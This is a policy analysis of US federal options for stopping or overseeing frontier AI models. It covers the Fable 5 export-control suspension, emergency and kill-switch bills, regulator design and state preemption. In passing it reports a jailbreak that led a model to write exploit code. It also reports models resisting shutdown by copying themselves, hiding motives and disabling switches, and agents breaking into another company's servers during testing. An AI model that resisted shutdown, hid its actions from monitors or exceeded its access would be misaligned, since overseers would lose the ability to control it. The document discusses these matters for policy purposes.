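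At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable or Mythos inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

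Lutnick's letter did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The concern came from Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) reported that the White House was also worried about China's access to Mythos 5.

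The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models it tested could write the same exploit code, including one of its own small models and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amazon or the government could check it by running the same prompts. If the result is right, the order took Fable 5 away from the public without removing the ability that worried officials.

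The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. Fable's users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

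Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the authority is at least plausible, particularly for weights. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and public access returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to advanced models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for research. Officials won concessions, but no statute requires Anthropic to keep its promises. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government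 standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

### What people concluded from it

Bullock takes no position on whether the order was wise. He argues that even if it was, officials were caught by surprise, improvised with powers that might not hold up in court, and gave Anthropic no due process. He concludes that Congress urgently needs to write a law. Rozenshtein agrees that Congress should set standards and a process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. On the day of the order, Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process.

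R Street, a free-market think tank, objects to the power itself, arguing that any later administration could now use export controls against any AI company without demonstrating harm. Officials put no such controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. The administration had also clashed with Anthropic in February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street expects foreign governments to treat the order as a reason to build their own AI or buy it elsewhere.

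The unequal treatment is troubling, though it does not prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. They may have feared that a wider jailbreak would expose hacking abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked. If Congress does nothing, officials will keep the power that R Street objects to, since they used it without any new law. A statute would address the objection only if it also barred improvised orders.

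Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text on Representative Trahan's website, would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a lesser danger, such as Chinese access to a useful hacking tool, could still use export controls. Congress could narrow this gap by stating that export rules do not cover ordinary use of a model inside the United States.

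### Corrective orders

The mildest proposal would leave the model on the market. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would add corrective orders, backed by penalties, that an official could use to make a developer fix a specified deficiency.

Suppose a licensed auditor finds that a company has nobody watching its security alerts at night. Under the July text, the auditor would recommend a fix and the company would have to respond, but it could do very little. A corrective order would make it hire the night staff or pay a fine. Bullock had criticized the June draft for the same weakness and doubted that courts would let an agency repair it by regulation.

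Orders that set a deadline for a fix suit most safety problems, which are serious but not emergencies. They are of little use when the harm could happen before the deadline.

### Emergency and shutdown orders

Congress has several stronger options. The table gives the terms of four of them, from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence needed | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
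| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act, July text) | A present or impending catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |
| Shutdown order (AI Kill Switch Act) | A covered incident, such as loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that the incident has occurred | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court within 60 days | Up to $20 million a day |
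| Block on release (Senate talks) | A model judged unsafe | Not settled | Not settled | Federal court | Not settled |
| Evaluation before deployment (Risk Evaluation Act) | Deployment of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Secretary of Energy runs the program | None, because the duty applies to every such model | No special procedure | At least $1 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes two stages. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

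The July text requires the risk, rather than the attack itself, to be present or impending, so the Secretary could probably act before there was any sign that someone was planning an attack. Anthropic's leaked draft might not allow action that early.

The process could be slow. Suppose the bill had been law in June and Lutnick had issued a provisional order on June 12. Anthropic could have applied for a hearing as late as June 22. Lutnick would then have had until July 22 to decide, and the order would have lapsed on July 27 unless he had issued a final one. Until then, no court could have reviewed the order except on constitutional grounds. The actual dispute ended sooner. The bill would have given Anthropic written reasons and a clear standard, but not necessarily a quicker return to the market. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week.

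The SAFE AI Act would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This power might cover more cases than the FRONTIER Act's, since a danger could be serious without threatening 50 deaths, but that depends on how the sponsors define "serious and immediate danger". They promise civil penalties and due process, and were still seeking advice on the text in November.

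Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their models. It would apply to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company without this ability could owe up to $2 million a day.

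The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a covered incident. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down
- a model causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend
- a model hiding an ability, intention or action from monitoring
- loss of control, which includes a model pursuing a goal nobody intended

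This trigger comes too late in some cases and is too broad in others. The department could not stop a model merely because tests showed it could help someone build a weapon. It probably could not have acted against Fable 5 either, because the concern there was misuse by people. But a coding agent that hid one failed test from its monitor would meet the definition. The bill does require a response proportionate to the incident, so the department might just order the company to disable one feature.

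Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill on September 16 that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, according to *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both bills assume that the switch will work. Semafor notes that models have already tried to resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. A company can turn off its own servers, but that won't stop a copy running elsewhere. The switch is still worth having, but these risks are a reason to test it regularly and guard the weights closely.

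### Powers that apply before release

The AI Safety Board bill would give the federal government access to a model 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 days under Trump's voluntary June order. The extra time would let specialists run longer tests, but if they found a serious danger, officials would need a separate power to delay the release.

Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September the negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government. They will also need to decide what happens if officials miss a deadline. OpenAI's June plan would let the developer go ahead, which the Institute for Security and Technology criticized. The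 opposite rule, however, would let an understaffed agency hold up every model.

The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, has the harshest minimum penalty. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control, deception and use as a weapon. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a model without complying. A company that released one anyway and left it available for 100 days would owe at least $100 million.

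The text of the U.S. Senate bill requires developers to participate in testing but does not require their models to pass, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet safety criteria before deployment. If a company cooperated fully and its model did badly, the department would give it a report on the risks and recommended safeguards, and the company could still release the model. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the tests and leaves unclear whether a developer has participated before they are finished, so a slow evaluation could delay the release of a safe model.

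The sponsors designed the program mainly to collect evidence. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. To turn the program into an approval system, Congress would need to add a standard for passing, a deadline and an appeals process.

### Published weights and internal use

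None of these powers can recall a model once its weights are public. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. Lieu said that his bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models because people can change them however they like after release (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Because the government can act on these models only before publication, there is a strong argument for testing them before release, even if Congress lets companies release closed models first and correct them later.

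A check just before release comes too late to address the risks of internal use. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research model, and the attack happened during a test, so a power to block releases would not have prevented it. The Risk Evaluation Act would require a developer to join the program once it started training, but the Act's ban covers only access outside the company.

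The Kill Switch Act might not have applied either, because it exempts structured testing. The department could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, but a court might disagree. The act also covers only technology that a company makes available to others. Of the bills with published text, only the FRONTIER Act clearly lets an official restrict a model that a company never makes available to others. The official would still have to know about the danger, so this power depends heavily on incident reports and outside examiners.

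### False alarms and delay

If few models are dangerous, even a good test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one release in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 releases, 20 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 98 of the 980 safe ones, so about 84 percent of its alarms would be false.

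That error rate may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a short pause and a closer look. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the June order on these grounds, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterward. The argument is reasonable for an order that lasts days, but it weakens as the weeks pass and officials have had time to check.

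False alarms also do harm. The organizations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access along with everyone else, and Commerce let a group of them resume only on June 26. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies with Fable 5 built into their software could lose service even if all their staff were American. The Kill Switch Act deals with this better than the other bills because it directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch customers to a backup or an earlier version.

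A partial restriction would often be enough. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular users or uses, or allow a model to operate only with specified safeguards. Under it, Lutnick could have required Anthropic to block the Amazon technique without otherwise restricting Fable 5. The June order was also partial on paper, since it covered only foreign nationals, but it became a total shutdown because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. Officials therefore need to ask whether a company can carry out an order before they issue it, unless the danger leaves no time.

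Officials also need a common way to judge jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The current draft scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how hard it is to find. The Amazon jailbreak would get a low score for added ability if other models could do the same work. Officials could use these measures, but they should decide for themselves what score justifies an order, because the companies have an interest in setting the threshold high.

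Routine checks before release would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. OpenAI released the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A 45-day review that started only when Astra was otherwise ready would have taken up much of the time between the two releases. Officials could avoid most of this delay by testing during the company's own final checks, though they would have to repeat some tests if the company then changed the model.

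### Political misuse

Officials could use the power to stop a model to hurt the company that makes it. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the Fable 5 order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Hegseth did not issue the order, but such remarks make it hard for the public to trust that the government had technical reasons for it.

The FRONTIER Act's main protection is its requirement that the Secretary give reasons. Congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. In a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A court could strike down a final order that was arbitrary, but judges applying that standard usually accept a decision with a reasonable explanation.

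Two features weaken these protections. The Secretary has to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice, so a political appointee could overrule the technical staff. The Secretary also has to prepare a technical assessment for a final order, but only if the department has already published relevant methods, so a Secretary could avoid the requirement by never publishing any. Congress should require the department to publish its methods by a fixed date.

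It should also make the Secretary explain why an order does not cover other models with similar abilities. Under such a rule, Lutnick would have had to say why Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, which would have been easy if he had a good answer.

### The comparison with aviation

An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets written safety standards before airlines can fly it. If a fault appears later, the FAA can require repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

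The Boeing 737 MAX shows why both powers matter. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty sensor readings had led flight-control software to push their noses down. Three days after the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. The approval process had missed the flaw, so the agency needed a way to act on new evidence.

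The comparison with aviation fails in important ways. Aviation standards draw on decades of accidents, but there is no agreed passing score for most of the dangers of frontier AI. An aircraft design also stays much the same between approved changes, while users can discover new abilities in an AI model months after its release. Developers would release several generations of models during a five-year review.

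Grounding a plane is also easier to enforce than stopping a model, because airlines know where their planes are and a parked plane cannot move itself. An unreleased aircraft poses little danger to the public, but an AI model can do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. An AI regulator would therefore need to monitor development as well as release, and to act before a developer published a dangerous model's weights.

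## Which institution should oversee advanced AI?

Rules on reporting, audits and emergency orders all need an office to carry them out, and the main bills disagree about which office it should be. A good overseer would need:

- technical staff who can test a model and challenge a developer's account of the results
- access to classified information about weapons and foreign hackers
- power to write binding rules and revise them as models change
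- funding that does not depend on a single year's budget
- enough independence to report bad news that a company or the White House would rather not hear

Some of these needs conflict. For example, the agencies with the best access to classified information do much of their work in secret, so the public can't easily judge how independent they are.

### CAISI's short history

CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models for the government, but it has never had power over the companies that make them. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, which does not regulate. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the institute set up a task force with defense, energy and intelligence agencies,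 which gave it a way to draw on classified expertise.

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* described a shift away from safety in general and toward ensuring "US dominance" of AI standards. The testing continued, and OpenAI reported that year that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A small expert team can be useful when a company cooperates, but CAISI cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release.

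The center has been unstable in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, left at about the same time. By November the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

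It also gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the $500,000 per person assumed earlier for federal examiners, that would pay for 20 people and leave nothing for computing.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. Kratsios was one of the White House officials who backed the 2025 moratorium.

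These accounts rely on unnamed officials, though ABC News describes a similar arrangement from different sources. Critics fear political appointees will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being near the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen. The end of publication is more worrying than the new reporting line because outsiders can no longer compare the center's findings with officials' accounts of them. Staff losses might explain the lack of publications just as well as politics could.

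Trump has also renamed the center and added a body above it. On September 29 he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the bills in Congress use other names. Days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026)). The force can coordinate agencies, but only Congress can give it the power to write binding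 rules for AI companies.

### The argument for starting early

Bullock argues that the government has to build expertise before it urgently needs it. His reasoning has five steps:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the government may have to intervene in serious ways.
3. The federal government will have to do most of this work, because the states lack the resources and the constitutional role.
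4. An agency cannot acquire the necessary skill in days or months.
5. Congress should therefore start building that skill as soon as possible.

The argument does not depend on a disaster being likely. Suppose Congress spent $100 million a year for three years, and the worst case was the disaster described earlier, with 100,000 deaths valued at $1.3 trillion. The spending would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of that disaster by 0.023 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,300. That is a small reduction, though whether an agency would achieve it is a matter of judgment.

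The dispute over Fable 5 is good evidence for the fourth step. Before Lutnick sent his letter, an office with enough skilled testers could have checked whether other models could write the same exploit code, so he would have known whether the order would achieve anything.

CAISI's history shows a weakness in the argument, because the government began building expertise in 2023 and then lost some of the people who had it. Early spending builds little lasting capacity if the experts leave before an emergency. Congress would have to give them reasons to stay, such as good pay, access to important models and confidence that someone will read their findings.

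### An enlarged CAISI

The most modest plan in Congress would keep CAISI roughly where it is. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The Commerce Secretary would run the center through an under secretary responsible for standards (House Science Committee, 2026). Obernolte called the funding "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

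Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would go much further by moving CAISI out of NIST and making it a regulator. It would authorize $100 million a year for three years, enough for about 200 specialists at the cost assumed above. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, but CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large frontier developers and spend them without further approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers nearly all its costs through fees. If the seven largest developers paid CAISI's whole budget, each would owe about $14 million a year.

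The draft would let the center pay experts up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. This is far above ordinary government pay, though leading AI companies offer top researchers several times as much. The draft would also remove a 15-person limit on the experts NIST can hire under its own special rules.

But the center would have 27 duties. Besides licensing auditors, it would develop ways to label AI-generated content, assess foreign competitors and draw up a list of occupations for job training. A director with 200 staff might struggle to keep enough of them assigned to dangerous models.

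The draft also makes the center both a voluntary adviser and a regulator, roles that don't fit together well. It would bar any government from regulating a company with information that the company gave the center as part of the center's listed duties. This protection encourages companies to share test results freely. But the listed duties also include reviewing audits and referring violations for enforcement, so a developer could argue that the center may not act on documents the developer supplied for an audit. Congress should limit the protection to information that companies volunteer.

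The section creating the center would expire after three years. Congress doesn't always renew expiring programs. In July 2023 it let a Homeland Security program that regulated high-risk chemical plants lapse, and inspectors lost the power to enforce its rules. Experts may also be reluctant to leave secure jobs for a center that might close after three years.

### A new office in the Commerce Department

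The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, does not mention CAISI. It gives nearly all the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that only one line, in the definitions, establishes this position. The bill authorizes no budget and no special hiring power, and its fee authority is narrower than the June draft's.

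The new office would have a heavy workload from the start. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing auditors, and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new report. The bill's July text requires public notice and comment on each regulation. If choosing the Under Secretary took two months and the public had 60 days to comment, the office would have about 60 days to hire staff, draft three sets of rules and revise them. Lutnick could lend it staff from CAISI, which may have only about 20.

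Trahan's November revision would replace the Under Secretary with an assistant secretary heading an Office of AI Security. This official would rank lower, but the president would nominate them and the Senate would have to confirm them. Senators could question the nominee in public, and the official would be less beholden to the Commerce Secretary. But confirmation often takes six months or more, so the first deadlines could pass before anyone took office. Congress could avoid this by assigning the work to an existing Senate-confirmed official until then.

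Neither title guarantees that the department would use its powers well. Bullock favors Commerce for its experience with rulemaking but doubts that Lutnick would make AI safety a priority. He notes that Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns and, unlike some other cabinet members, had not publicly changed his mind after Mythos. Bullock still supports passing a good law, so that the powers exist if officials later want to use them.

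Lutnick was willing to act drastically against Fable 5, which suggests a further danger. A secretary could neglect the routine work of writing standards and reviewing reports, then overreact in an emergency because that work had not been done. Fixed deadlines would help prevent this neglect, especially if a court could enforce them.

### Energy, the NSA and Homeland Security

Three other agencies have strengths that Commerce lacks. The table compares them with a Commerce office and a new independent agency. All five would rely on annual appropriations unless Congress let them charge fees.

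| Institution | Technical staff | Classified information | Rulemaking | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | A small AI testing team with recent departures | Mostly through other agencies | Long experience | A duty to promote American business |
| Energy | Weapons scientists and computing experts at national laboratories | Extensive | Some, such as appliance standards | Partnerships with AI companies |
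| National Security Agency | Leading experts on hacking | Extensive | Little experience with private industry | Secrecy, and its own use of hacking tools |
| Homeland Security | Specialists in defending computer networks | Substantial | Experience in transport and chemical security | Control by a political appointee |
| New independent agency | None at first | Only after staff get clearances | Whatever Congress grants | The president's power to fire its members |

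The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Their staff already have the clearances to test whether a model reveals weapons secrets. The Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill, would give the department 90 days to start a testing program. The bill also provides for classified assessments by outside experts and for blind evaluations.

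*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to prevent premature superintelligence, welcomes the program as a foundation for later regulation. It objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. The objection is right about the period before training, but a company must take part in the program once it starts to train a covered model.

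Under the program, the department would write a plan for permanent oversight, which could recommend more funding, a new office or a new agency. The program would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. But the department has an interest in the industry's success. In November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI, and it has since signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

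The National Security Agency (NSA) already leads the voluntary tests under Trump's June order. The order (Federal Register, 2026) assigns the work on secure deployment to the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, CISA. They need only consult Commerce. The NSA's expertise is in hacking, so it would be a poor choice to run the whole system. Its officials may also want to keep a flaw secret to use against foreign networks, even when fixing it would make the public safer.

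CISA works with the power companies, hospitals and banks that an AI attack might hit, so it could warn them quickly about a dangerous model. The June order proposes a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy*, this resembles an earlier plan for an information-sharing center that Homeland Security would lead with CAISI and the national cyber director. However, CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and it knows more about defending networks than about how developers train models. Its staffing and expertise are therefore a weak basis for the shutdown power that the AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security, its parent department.

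Congress could divide the work among several agencies. The laboratories and the NSA could test models for the dangers they know best, and CISA could pass on warnings. One office would still have to combine the results, write the rules and answer to Congress for them. Commerce is the most practical place for that office, provided the law gives the office its own budget and staff.

### A separate agency

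Congress could instead create a board or commission outside any department. The best argument for this comes from the history of nuclear power. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress decided that the two jobs conflicted and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while the promotional work eventually passed to the Energy Department. The June draft would recreate the conflict inside CAISI, whose purposes would include both speeding up AI adoption and reducing AI's risks.

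A commission with members from both parties might also survive a change of president better than an office run by one appointee. But it would start with no staff, computers or secure buildings. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, even though it took over employees and powers from existing regulators. Several generations of frontier models could appear in a year.

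The idea of a dedicated office inside a department, a compromise, predates the current bills. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing, but Congress did not act on it. If Congress creates such an office now, it could keep the job of promoting AI elsewhere and move the office out of the department once it is working.

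### What the Supreme Court would allow

The Constitution limits how independent any of these bodies can be. The president must nominate the most senior federal officers and the Senate must confirm them, but Congress may let a department head alone appoint "inferior" officers. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary could not make final decisions for the government unless a Senate-confirmed official could review their work.

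The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary raises a similar problem. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, yet the Under Secretary would write binding rules, and the section granting that power does not mention review by the Secretary. The office would probably survive a challenge. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court upheld the appointment of a health panel's members because the Health Secretary could fire them and review their recommendations, and a court could conclude that Lutnick would have similar control over the Under Secretary. But this defense weakens as the Under Secretary gains more freedom from Lutnick. Trahan's revision avoids the problem by requiring Senate confirmation.

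A defect here would be serious because the act would also displace state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it a "bold bet" to replace them with a federal version that might not survive review.

Protecting an official from dismissal is harder. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court let Congress bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it refused to extend that protection to an agency with a single director. In 2025 it let Trump remove members of several commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission, while they challenged their dismissals in court, and it agreed to reconsider the 1935 decision. In one of those cases, *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), the majority stressed that the agencies probably exercised considerable executive power. An AI commission that wrote binding rules and stopped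 models would also exercise a great deal of executive power. Congress should therefore assume that a president could fire the head of any AI regulator.

Court decisions also affect what such a regulator could do. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, but said that Congress may expressly authorize an agency to define a term. When Congress does so, judges mainly check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set.

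The FRONTIER Act explicitly delegates the definition of some terms but not others. It directs the Under Secretary to set criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model, so a court should give those criteria considerable weight. It has no similar provision for "loss of control". If the Under Secretary ruled that the phrase covers any agent that reaches the internet without permission, a developer could sue, and a judge would choose the best reading without deferring to the office's experts. Adding "as the Under Secretary defines by regulation" would largely fix this. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow", which may reassure companies but gives them more grounds to challenge an ambitious rule.

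Courts may read a very broad grant of power narrowly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could make a decision of vast economic and political significance. A general instruction to keep AI safe might therefore not let an official ban a whole class of models. If Congress wants the regulator to have that power, it should say so explicitly.

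Congress can still get some independent scrutiny from a body that only investigates, such as the Government Accountability Office. The president cannot fire its head, who serves a 15-year term. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give this official the power to carry out laws, so the office could not license auditors or stop a model. But it could read the AI regulator's unpublished test results every year and tell Congress whether political appointees had altered or suppressed them.

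## Should federal rules replace state laws or set a minimum?

Congress will have to decide how a federal AI law would affect existing state laws. A federal maximum would stop California, New York and Illinois from requiring more of developers than federal law does, while a federal minimum would let them.

### The case for one national rule

A frontier developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. Training a separate version for Illinois would be impractical, so the strictest state rule on training tends to become the rule everywhere. Representative Houchin, one of the June draft's sponsors, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause America to fall behind China, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

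Duplicate requirements also cost money without making anyone safer. If 20 states each required a separate yearly audit of the same safety framework, at the $2.5 million per audit assumed earlier, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend $50 million a year, or a tenth of its revenue, on audits.

The industry's estimate is far larger but less useful. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what the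 three frontier laws cost.

There is also a democratic argument for uniform rules. A company that cannot afford to leave California will follow California's rules nationwide, but people in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators. Courts may not prevent this. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. That decision makes it harder for the Justice Department's task force to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. If Congress wants to stop one large state from setting policy for the rest, it will probably have to pass a law.

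### How far state laws conflict

The three state frontier laws do not conflict in the strict sense, because a company can obey them all. They would conflict if, for example, one state made developers keep users' records for five years and another made them delete the records after 90 days. The laws do differ in their deadlines, penalties and audits, as described earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with the June draft, notes that New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep ownership information on file with a state agency. A company can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest deadline, filing the extra forms and, from 2028, undergoing the yearly audit that Illinois requires.

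The wider patchwork of state AI laws is less severe than the number of bills suggests. CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131, about 12 percent. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that most state AI laws enacted so far either do little, for example by setting up study committees, or impose no mandates on developers or deployers.

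MultiState also finds that state legislatures are paying more attention to substantive rules each session. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it. California's November recommendations could cause a real conflict, because the state might order a company to shut down a model that a federal agency was using. For frontier models, a patchwork of differing state rules is still mostly a prediction, but it is more plausible than it was in 2025.

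### The case for a floor

States have acted before Congress, and Congress has borrowed from them. Bullock notes that some of the June draft's transparency provisions come almost word for word from California's SB 53.

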